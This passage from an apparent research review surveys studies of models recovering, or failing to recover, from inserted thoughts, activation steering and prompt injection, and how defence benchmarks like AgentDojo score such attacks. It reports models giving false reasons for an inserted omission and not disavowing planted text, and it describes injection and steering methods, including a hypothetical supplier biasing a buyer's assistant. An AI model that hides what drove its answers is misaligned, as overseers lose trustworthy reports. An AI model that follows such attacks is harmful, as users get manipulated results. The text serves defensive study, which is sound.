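*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition and recovery on the same material. The main subjects were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions covered maths, science and coding. The unhelpful thoughts were of four types: vague rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question.

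In the recognition test, the researchers showed the model a question and a thought, and asked, for example, whether the thought solved that question or a different one. The large models were almost perfect at spotting unrelated thoughts. All the models were poor at spotting wrong solutions, which requires checking the working or solving the problem.

The researchers then placed the same thoughts at the start of the model's own thinking and let it continue. Every model averaged above 70% accuracy without an inserted thought. Accuracy fell with every type of inserted thought, and the worst case was a loss of 92% of the model's original accuracy. A model that could identify a passage about photosynthesis as irrelevant to a polynomial might still continue writing about photosynthesis when the passage appeared in its own thinking.

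Some of these losses come from a harsh test. The printed examples of altered and wrong solutions end with a boxed final answer, which gives a model little reason to go on thinking. The short versions of the unrelated thoughts are a fairer test, because they stop after the first 10% and leave the model plenty of room to change course. On these, larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. The smallest model's score was 1.3 times that of the largest, although the largest was better both at recognising such thoughts and at solving the questions normally. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is a reason not to assume that size helps, but it doesn't show how today's largest models behave.

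Telling the models to spot and correct their mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted thought raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points for most types, and by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and full-length altered ones. Even so, the models regained at most about half of their normal accuracy on those two types.

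### Reasons the model doesn't report

Yang and colleagues measured whether inserted thoughts harmed the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also asked the models to explain the answer afterwards. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking that told it to leave that item out, for either a plausible reason (pseudoscientists have misused Einstein's name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). In a follow-up message, they asked the model why the item was missing.

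| Model | Item still listed: extreme reason | Plausible reason | Model disclosed the reason: extreme | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the inserted sentence had a very large effect. The models usually gave a different reason for the omission, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

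The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues also appear to have asked the follow-up question after every response with an inserted reason, even when the response still listed the item and there was no omission to explain. This could have lowered the rate for DeepSeek-R1, which often kept the item, but it can't explain the low rate for Qwen3-8B, which dropped the item in more than 90% of the extreme cases and disclosed the reason in 1%.

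Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-8B's activations during these explanations line up with a direction associated with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But the correlation they highlight, 0.56, is the highest for any of the 50 items. A model could also give a conventional reason because people usually answer such questions that way, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from concealment.

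None of the models had rejected the inserted reason, so this isn't residual influence after a recovery, but it does show that asking an assistant to explain its answer is a poor way to check for influence. Suppose an outsider tampers with the assistant's thinking so that it marks down supplier Y, and the buyer asks why Y came last. The assistant might cite Y's delivery times, and the buyer would have no reason to look further.

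### Bypassing, correcting and propagating an error

An inserted reason can change a list without making it wrong. With an inserted error, there is a right answer to compare with. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had already answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Across 21,238 continuations, the model did one of three things:

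- In 45.3% it bypassed the error, reaching the right answer without mentioning it.
- In 26.9% it pointed out the error and reached the right answer.
- In 27.8% it propagated the error, ending with a wrong answer.

These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error propagated, for Gemma and two other models.

| Model | School maths | Exam-style knowledge questions | Hard reasoning problems |
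|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The errors also differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu altered numbers in both an easy and a hard task for comparison. Gemma propagated 3.9% of these errors in school maths and 64.5% in a set of long arithmetic problems. This is probably because a model that can solve a problem without its written steps loses little when one of them is wrong, while a model near the limit of its ability relies on them. Anchoring follows a similar pattern, since irrelevant numbers have less influence on models with a firm answer of their own. DeepSeek's low rates suggest that training on reasoning also helps.

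The 40.9% for hard reasoning is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of these problems, human annotators found propagation in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' rate was still higher than the rates they found in the other two tasks.

The line between bypassing and correcting is much less certain. Jia and Mu had another model label the continuations that ended correctly, and the share it labelled as bypassing ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four wordings of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, and tended to label as bypassing what the model had labelled as correction. Gemma therefore probably corrected itself less than 26.9% of the time.

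*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024), an older study that relied on hand labelling, found that recoveries that name the error and silent recoveries don't rise and fall together. The researchers raised a number in a maths solution by either 1 or 101, and all three of their models recovered more often from the larger error. With that error, GPT-4 made more recoveries that named the error and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made many more silent recoveries and slightly fewer that named the error. Counting only the visible corrections would therefore have made Claude seem slightly worse at handling large errors, even though it recovered from them more often.

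### What makes a model retract

A model can also fail to take back an answer that it has the knowledge to reject. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tests this with questions that typically look like "Name a politician born in New York City." The model answers "Hillary Clinton", but when asked separately where Clinton was born, it gives a different city. Yang and Jia collected such wrong answers, put them back into the model's reply and let it continue.

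The smaller models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On questions about birthplaces, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them, and two other models of similar size retracted 11% and 13%. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53%. The answers that the models did retract were usually wrong, about 90% of the time for both Llama models.

Yang and Jia then looked for a signal in the model's activations that would predict a retraction. They trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated trivia questions, and applied it at the point where the model finished the name. The classifier predicted retractions better than it predicted whether the answer was right. They call this signal the model's momentary belief. On this account, a model that fails to retract a wrong answer has the relevant fact stored but isn't treating the answer as wrong at that moment. Ordinary uncertainty measures,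 such as how much the answer varied between attempts, predicted retractions hardly better than chance.

Activation steering showed that the signal helps cause retractions. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards "wrong" at the end of the name, it retracted 93% of its wrong answers and, the published rates imply, about 87% of its right ones. When they steered it the other way, it retracted fewer than 1% of its wrong answers. Retraction therefore depends on the model's momentary belief about its answer, whether or not that belief is correct.

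Llama fails to retract some wrong answers simply because it stops writing too soon. Without steering, it stopped immediately after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. Adding the word "is" after the name forced it to continue, and retractions of wrong answers rose from 26% to 57%. The same change had no effect on questions about the children of little-known parents.

Yang and Jia count a retraction whether or not a right answer follows. When asked for a poet born in Panama City, one steered model named a poet, said that the poet came from San Juan, and offered nobody else. The researchers also tested final answers on 188 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong. When they steered the model towards "wrong" exactly where the first mistake occurred, it reached the right answer in 37.8% of cases, so most answers stayed wrong even with doubt added in the ideal place. Steering it towards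 "right" at the same place also led to the right answer in 17.6% of cases, so some of the improvement probably came from disturbing the model at all. The difference, about 20 points, is a better estimate of how much the doubt itself helped.

Written doubt has much the same effect as steering. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models state their confidence after every step of a maths solution. At the first mistake, their average confidence in the step was still between 95% and 99.9%. Theron then replaced the stated figure with 10% and let the model continue. This raised the recovery rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with writing 95% in the same place. The highest rate was 38.5%, in a version that also told the model to rethink. The model sometimes solved each of these problems, so the remaining failures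 weren't simply due to a lack of ability.

Writing the same 10% after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Doubt made the models revise both correct and incorrect work. Similarly, withdrawing a fact led Park and colleagues' models to abandon answers that still had support. An attacker could exploit this by planting doubt about a sound conclusion instead of inserting a false claim.

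### What "wait, that's wrong" is evidence of

A spontaneous "that's wrong" from an ordinary chat model is decent evidence that the model now treats its last answer as false. Because such models rarely retract answers, it is also decent evidence that the answer was false. Neither inference carries over easily to reasoning models, which Yang and Jia excluded because these models constantly interrupt themselves.

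Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes from their 70-billion-parameter model after a short unrelated thought. In 29 of the failures, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to recheck its work on the wrong problem. Even if all 30 successes contained such a pause, seeing one would multiply the odds of recovery by

(30/30) / (29/30) ≈ 1.03

which is practically nothing. The content of the remark is more informative. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed that it was answering the wrong question, while in at most 2 of the failures did it return to the right one. A remark like that multiplies the odds by at least (16/30) / (2/30) = 8, although the samples are small.

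In the supplier case, "Wait, let me double-check the delivery times" would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant had recovered from X's injected line. "Wait, my reason for preferring X came from X's own instruction" would be better evidence, because it identifies the problem. It still wouldn't show that the new ranking matches the one the assistant would have produced without the line. The wording can also come from training alone, as with McKenzie and colleagues' small model.

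A model's failure to mention inserted content also doesn't show that the content is still influencing it. In 9 of the 30 successes, the model didn't notice the problem while thinking but recovered in its reply by reasoning from the original question. In about 40% of the continuations where Opus resisted a prefill, it gave its usual preference without acknowledging the inserted text.

### A right answer after steps that stay wrong

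A model can give the right answer without correcting an inserted error in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began the thinking of four open models with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one example, the mistake carried through to a total of $20 at the end of the thinking, but the model then gave the user the right answer, $18.

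On school maths, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 usually gave the right answer while their thinking stayed wrong. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases, and the models corrected the thinking itself in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected its thinking more often, in 42.7% of cases, and corrected only its answer in another 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally without writing this down. Another possible explanation is that a model ignores its thinking and solves the problem again from the question. The researchers tested this by hiding the question, and separately by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted in both tests, so solving the problem again can't fully explain it.

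An error in the working doesn't affect a user who sees only the final answer of $18, but an agent often reuses its working. Suppose an inserted error gives supplier Y the wrong shipping cost, but the assistant still ranks the suppliers correctly. If it saves its working as notes, they will still contain the wrong cost when the buyer later asks for a budget.

Models seem much worse at recovering from their own errors than from inserted ones. Phan and colleagues report that without an inserted error, models reached a right answer after wrong thinking on at most 1.9% of all questions, but on most questions there was no error to recover from. The model with the 1.9% rate had wrong thinking on 17.5% of questions, so it recovered from about 11% of its errors. In Theron's data, 231 of 2,017 solutions with a verified mistake (also about 11%) ended with the right answer. Models tend to make their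 own mistakes on questions they find hard, while Phan and colleagues inserted errors into many questions that the models could easily solve. High recovery rates from experiments like theirs may therefore not hold for an injected error in a difficult task.

Most of these experiments check only the model's final output. Yang and colleagues and Theron score final answers, as do Yang and Jia in their maths test. Hao and colleagues check whether an item is on the list, and Wang and colleagues record the final choice. Phan and colleagues score the conclusion of the thinking separately, but not the steps that lead to it. Jia and Mu, like Yee and colleagues, look at whether the model points out the error, but not whether every later step is free of it. None of them compares the later steps with those from a matched run without the error, so nobody yet knows how much of an inserted error typically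 remains in the working behind a correct answer.

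## Concepts steered into a model's activations

Text that someone inserts into a reply stays in the context, where the model can return to it at any point. Activation steering adds no text. A researcher can set its strength, apply it to chosen tokens and switch it off halfway through an answer, so it should be a good way to measure what remains after an influence ends. But most steering experiments leave it on for the whole answer. Steering also requires control of the software that runs the model, so Supplier X couldn't steer the buyer's assistant from a web page.

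### Finding a direction and adding it

Steering replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength. Researchers usually find the direction *v* by subtraction. They run the model on examples that involve the concept and on examples that don't, record the activations at the same layer and position, and compare the averages:

*v* = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

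Suppose each activation in a layer had only two numbers (real layers have thousands). If the activations average (3, 1) for text about cats and (1, 1) for other text, *v* is the difference, (2, 0). Steering with *α* = 1.5 adds (3, 0), which turns an activation of (0.5, 2) into (3.5, 2). The model then continues as if the text were about cats, though the prompt never mentions them.

The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets, so if the cat examples were also more cheerful, *v* would point partly towards cheerfulness. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, averaged over 100 examples of each kind for concepts such as politeness. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words.

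McKenzie and colleagues took most of their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, each with its own direction. Software labels the features, and the labels are often unreliable, which is another possible reason why a feature labelled as body positions could produce a remark about optics.

### Recovery under constant steering

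McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B and four smaller models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every token. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, then scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the concept. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each concept so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100.

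Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of the 4,877, its last attempt also scored higher than its first. The researchers call this *endogenous steering resistance*, meaning recovery by the model itself while the steering continues. The rate was below 1% for each of the smaller models. No model started over in any of 7,892 unsteered responses, so the steering caused the restarts. Directions made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

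A restart counts as a success if it scores higher than the first attempt, so a rise from 10 to 20 would count. Even by this standard, only about half of the restarts succeeded. The answer about probability rose from 0 to 75 but still contained the stray mention of Snell's law. Unsteered answers averaged about 91.

The 3.8% figure also excludes responses that drifted back to the question without saying so. The researchers built a second judge to find these, but dropped it after a person rated a sample of the same responses. The person's average rating was 3.3 for responses that the judge had given at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. Some of those responses had never gone off topic.

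Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the rate of restarts to 31.7% and the rate of successful restarts to 14.8%. About half of restarts still improved the answer. Llama generated "wait" more often, but the word was no better a sign of recovery than before.

### What starts a correction and what sustains it

A restart could mean that the model had registered the steering, or just that it had read its own off-topic text. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and gave them to the same model with steering off, as the start of its own answer. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length, and about 95% of the corrections improved the score. When steering stayed on, the same prompts led to corrections only 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of those helped.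 (These prompts had produced long digressions, which excludes early recoveries and explains why the steered rate is below 7.4%.)

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. When the model writes "Wait, I made a mistake!", it disavows its earlier text but doesn't report that anyone altered its activations, so this doesn't count as detecting the steering. The gap between 95% and 50% suggests that the steering that is still active harms second attempts more than the off-topic text above them does. But the 95% and the 3.8% share a weakness, because both come from comparing the correction with a bad opening instead of with an answer that never went wrong.

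Once a model has written a few sentences on topic, those sentences alone might keep it on topic. The researchers tested this with 447 recovery episodes. In each condition below, steering was on while the model wrote the text that the judge scored for relevance.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
| Continuing from on-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

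The borrowed on-topic text was as long as the model's own corrected text but produced only about half the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the rest. The model's own correction may be more useful context than ordinary on-topic text, correcting may activate other internal mechanisms, or the steering may give the model information about what to suppress.

Selection may also explain some of the gap between 54.5 and 30.4. The researchers counted an episode as resistance only if the score improved, so the 54.5 comes from text already known to be better than what preceded it. The continuations that scored 30.4 weren't selected this way. The experiment also had no unsteered condition, so it doesn't show how far 54.5 falls below the score of a normal answer.

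Measurements inside the network are similarly hard to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features associated with self-correction. Switching these off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features of similar strength did not. The features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in responses that needed no correction, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. They take this as a sign that some off-topic influence remains. They may be right, but the steering was still on after the correction, and roughly half of the 26 features show no clear difference in activity between off-topic and on-topic text or are more active on on-topic text.

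Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often after training on examples of self-correction, but it succeeded no more often, whether those examples made up 10% or 90% of the training data. The model may have learned only the phrases of self-correction, but the constant steering may also have limited how good a second attempt could be. Training a model while steering it might distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers didn't try this.

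### Training a model to notice steering

A model could also be trained to report the steering itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a concept had been injected and to name it. They added each concept's direction at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. On 121 concepts that were not in the training data, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven models reported an injection when there wasn't one.

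They then steered five of the models towards a specific wrong answer on 150 factual questions. The last two columns give the share of trials in which the model produced that wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered answer given before training | Steered answer given after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
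| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every model became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Models that learned to detect injections better didn't consistently show larger increases. Qwen2.5-7B detected far more injections than DeepSeek but became only slightly easier to steer.

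Part of the increase comes from how the original models failed. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's responses were incoherent, and an incoherent response can't count as the chosen wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent under the same steering, so they had more chances to give that answer.

The training also lowered Gemma's scores from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gemma also had the largest increase in steered answers, perhaps because a model that has lost some of its knowledge is easier to push towards a wrong answer.

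A test with harmful requests shows the same problem. Without steering, the original Qwen2.5-32B complied with 1% of them and the trained version with 23%. The strongest steering towards compliance raised these figures to 19% and 55%, increases of 18 and 32 points, so the different starting points don't account for the whole gap. But the trained model's refusals were already weaker, which might have made them easier to overcome. Comparing the trained models with others that had the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated task would help to test this explanation.

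Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured detection and behaviour in separate trials. In the detection trials they asked the models about injected thoughts, and in the factual trials they asked only the factual question. They also injected different directions in the two kinds of trial. They made both sets by subtraction, so the trained models could probably have detected many of the wrong-answer directions, but the factual prompts didn't ask about them. The study therefore shows that training a model to detect steering doesn't protect it from being steered, but it doesn't show a model reporting the steering and then following it in the same response.

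It also leaves out weak steering. In the researchers' analysis, the strength of the signal available to a detector is

signal = *α*√(*v*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*v*)

where *Σ* describes how the activations normally vary. Doubling the steering strength doubles the signal, and a push stands out more in a direction where activations usually vary little. Gemma detected no injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The tests on factual questions and harmful requests used strengths of 4 and above, so they can't show whether a push too weak to notice would still tip a close decision.

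### Separate routes to the report and the answer

Fonseca Rivera and Africa propose that reporting and answering use different pathways, which would partly explain their result. They followed injected directions through Gemma and found that different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction, which led the model to report that it had detected something. They also predicted what an injected concept would look like by the last layer and inserted that prediction there. This produced a report as often as ordinary steering did, while inserting the original direction at the last layer did not. On their account, the signal behind the report never feeds back to counteract the steering's effect on other words.

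They traced only the route to the report, so their evidence for a separate route to the answer is indirect. The account is plausible, because a signal that becomes clear late in the network leaves few layers in which to repair the answer. But the damage from fine-tuning could produce the same pattern even if the two routes overlapped.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines models with no special training in detecting injected concepts. In Gemma3-27B, some features promote the answer "No" by default when someone asks about an injected thought. An injected concept activates other features that suppress these default "No" features, which allows the model to say yes. Naming the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%,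 while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Whether a model reports an injection therefore depends on trained habits as well as on whether the injection is present.

These results support the idea that separate mechanisms are involved in noticing an injected concept and naming it. They only partly support the wider claim about reporting and acting, because naming a concept is different from being influenced by it when ranking suppliers.

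Lindsey gives a small example in which a model's report and the injected concept's influence appear in the same response. When the direction for "ocean" was added to its activations, a Claude model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts on about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Its reports of an injected concept were therefore informative, unlike its denials.

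### Moving the disavowal itself

An injection can also change whether a model says it meant to write text that someone else put in its reply. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Without an injection, the model normally called it an accident.

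Lindsey then added the direction for "bread" to the activations for the sentence, before the prefilled word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 less often said it hadn't meant to say the word, and in the printed examples it invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the direction for a random word didn't have the same effect.

Adding "bread" after the prefill, while the model processed the question about its intentions, didn't produce a similar drop either. If the direction had only made the model more likely to accept anything about bread, the timing shouldn't have mattered. Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier activations for signs that it had planned to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network. The layer best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, was ineffective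 here, so the two kinds of report probably rely on different mechanisms.

The measure somewhat overstates how fully the model accepted the word. If it first claimed the word and later backed away, as it did in the "bread" example, Lindsey didn't count the reply as disowning it.

An attacker with this kind of access could therefore insert text and also keep the model from disavowing it. Someone running the buyer's assistant could write "X looks like the strongest option" into its notes and try to steer it into treating the remark as its own. Lindsey tested only single words, and it may be harder to make a model accept a whole judgment about a supplier as its own. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a missing disavowal as evidence that nobody tampered with the text.

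### After the steering stops

After steering is switched off, the cache still holds altered keys and values for the tokens the model processed under steering, and the text it wrote during that time is still in the context. When McKenzie and colleagues gave off-topic text to an unsteered model, they removed the altered cache and kept only the text. Other experiments have left the altered cache in place.

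Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. They tested four open models on refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely and giving the final answer to a maths problem in one of two formats. Brief steering often had much of the effect of steering every token, and did less damage to general ability. The formatting result is the most striking because the model had to reason through the problem before writing the line that the steering was meant to change.

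They also work out how strongly one token must be steered to imitate weaker steering of many:

strength for one token = strength for many × (attention to all the steered tokens ÷ attention to the one token)

If ten steered tokens receive equal attention, steering just one of them takes ten times the strength to get the same effect. This formula is an approximation for a single attention operation. In a test that compared steering one token with steering 128, the predicted strength gave the closest match of the strengths tried.

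Zhu and Zhu picked the layers and strengths that worked best on a separate set of examples, so the effect of steering with arbitrary settings might fade sooner. They also leave open what makes the effect persist. In one example, the model's first word after the steering was "Sorry", followed by a refusal. The altered cache of keys and values could have sustained that refusal, but so could the word "Sorry" by itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) shows that changing the cache can be enough to start such an effect. A single edit to the cache, made after the model had read the prompt, steered the text that followed.

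Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated the effect of the key-value cache. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards one of nine concepts while it processed a fixed opening exchange, then removed the steering and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The text was identical with and without the injection, so only the cached keys and values could affect the answer. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, these figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. A similar document made the larger Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so adding one doesn't reliably improve reports.

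The concept was still present despite the low figure of 0.3%. When the researchers decoded each layer's output as if it were the last, they found a strong signal for "yes" that faded in the final two or three layers. With another prompt, they could identify some injected concepts from a late layer, including "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Identification worked best under a prompt where the model's yes-or-no reports were no better than chance.

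The injection also affected answers to unrelated questions after it was removed. Answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and by at most 8.0 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They shifted by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. As with anchoring, the model seems to be less affected when it has a firm answer.

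Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring residual influence from steering, because it has a matched control and the steering is off when the model answers. However, it used only four of the questions that people often get wrong, and the model had not gone off course and recovered beforehand. None of the studies turns off the steering when a model outputs "wait" and compares the rest of its answer with an unsteered run.

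A concept can also remain inside the network without reaching the output. In an experiment without steering, Lindsey told models to copy a sentence and not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". While they wrote, most models still represented the word more strongly than other unrelated words, though less strongly than when told to think about it. In Opus 4.1 the difference disappeared by the last layer, while in the Claude 3 models some of it remained. A trace in the activations is a reason to test behaviour, but it doesn't prove that behaviour has changed.

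How much of the effect remains also depends on where in the network the added direction is removed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a direction at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases tested, the effect on the task disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. Apparently, the earlier layers had not turned the direction into a change that would persist after the subtraction.

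Reversing an influence may also take more effort than causing it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) replaced a model's activations during an answer to turn wrong answers into right ones, or the reverse. A single replacement corrected 29.2% of wrong answers at step 1, but only 12.5% by step 3. Continuing the correction for four steps raised its success rate to 33.3%. These percentages would fit 7, 3 and 8 successes out of 24, so the exact figures are uncertain. Turning right answers wrong worked equally well at any step. If this asymmetry holds more widely, a model that steering has pushed towards a wrong answer may stay wrong after the steering ends.

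## What tests of prompt-injection defences count and what they miss

Developers usually test an agent's defences by planting an injection where the agent will read it, then checking whether the agent does the attacker's task and whether it still does the user's. This is simpler than steering, and it reflects an attacker who can only post text on a web page and can't change the model's activations. Many developers use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools in four settings (banking, travel, Slack messages and office work) and tasks such as setting up a recurring payment. The injections appear in the tools' output, such as the subject line of a bank transfer.

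### Three scores

Papers that use AgentDojo usually report three percentages. *Usefulness without attack*, which they call benign or clean utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes without injections. *Usefulness under attack* is the same share with injections in place. The third is the attack success rate. *ChatInject* (2025) argues that the last two together give "a comprehensive view of agent behavior".

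Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without injections and 72 with them, and carries out the attacker's goal in 3 runs. Those 3 runs can explain at most 3 of the 8 lost tasks, so at least 5 must have another cause, such as refusals, distraction or ordinary variation between runs. Measuring usefulness under attack therefore picks up some effects that the attack success rate misses, but it doesn't show what caused them.

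Both scores also depend on what the benchmark checks. If someone turned the supplier case into a test, with a recommendation for X as the attacker's goal and a correct ranking as the user's task, the scores would respond like this:

| Effect of the injected line | Attack success rate | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| X rises from last to first | Counts it | Counts it |
| X rises from last to second | Misses it | Counts it |
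| X falls from first to last as a punishment | Misses it | Counts it |
| The assistant refuses to rank anyone | Misses it | Counts it |
| X stays last, but its delivery terms sound better than they are | Misses it | Misses it |

The last column assumes that the benchmark specifies the right order. For a task like this it may not, and its designers might check only that the assistant sent a list with all three names. In that case, measuring usefulness under attack would detect only the refusal.

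AgentDojo's official check counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal in full. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) adds a looser label for harmful actions that include the attacker's details, such as an account number. For example, the looser label caught a transfer to the attacker's account that the official check missed because the subject line was wrong, even though the attacker would have received the money.

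Partial success is also harder to judge consistently. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to 14,560 runs of one agent system. The methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). By the first method, the model was exposed to injected content in another 21.6% of runs but neither complied, even partially, nor explicitly refused. Any residual influence in those runs wouldn't appear in the attack success rate.

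A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent wasn't capable enough to carry out the attack. *ASPI* (2026) warns of this for models that complete few user tasks. Usefulness can even rise under attack. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an injection in a simulated household raised completed runs on one task from one in five to four in five, apparently because it drew the agent's attention to an egg that the task needed. In another task, the agent appeared to recover, returning to its work in all five runs after following an injection. But it never finished more than two thirds of the task, because it had already broken the mug it was supposed to put away.

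Researchers don't always use the names of these measures in the same way. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a task the full score for "utility under attack" if any one of several attacks achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's, even if the user's task fails in all the other attempts. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports a "residual" attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that still succeed when a defence is running. This rate doesn't measure any influence that remains after an attack fails.

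Definitions can also be broader than the scores reported with them. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful attack as one that changes the agent's next action to one that isn't equivalent for the task. This is close to a comparison with a clean control, and it would cover many of the subtler effects in the table. But the paper's attack success rate counts only payloads that achieve their goal. Its overall score for a defence multiplies the share of failed attacks by usefulness without attack, so damage to the user's task during a failed attack doesn't lower the score. The paper does report usefulness under attack separately.

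### Wrong answers that look right

A test can also miss an effect that its designers never set as an attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NTBench, a benchmark for finding such gaps. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes that give a start time of 10 a.m. A *fixed-target* attack injects a request for something unrelated, such as printing the word "HACKED". A *near-target* attack injects a request for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m.

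A near target must keep much of the legitimate answer or action while making it wrong or harmful. In one AgentDojo task, the correct action is to schedule a recurring payment of 50.0 for 1 April. The near targets are the same payment on 2 April (wrong) and a payment of 51.0 on the right date (harmful). The fixed target is to change the user's password. Another model generated the near targets. It was told to stay close to the correct answer but was given no numerical limit on the distance. In a sample that Gong and colleagues had people check, 98.0% of the wrong targets for agent tasks were in fact wrong.

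An attack counted as successful if the model made the specified error in a run with the injection but not in a run without it. The table gives success rates for a single attempt.

| Model and setting | Fixed target | Near target, wrong | Near target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDojo | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
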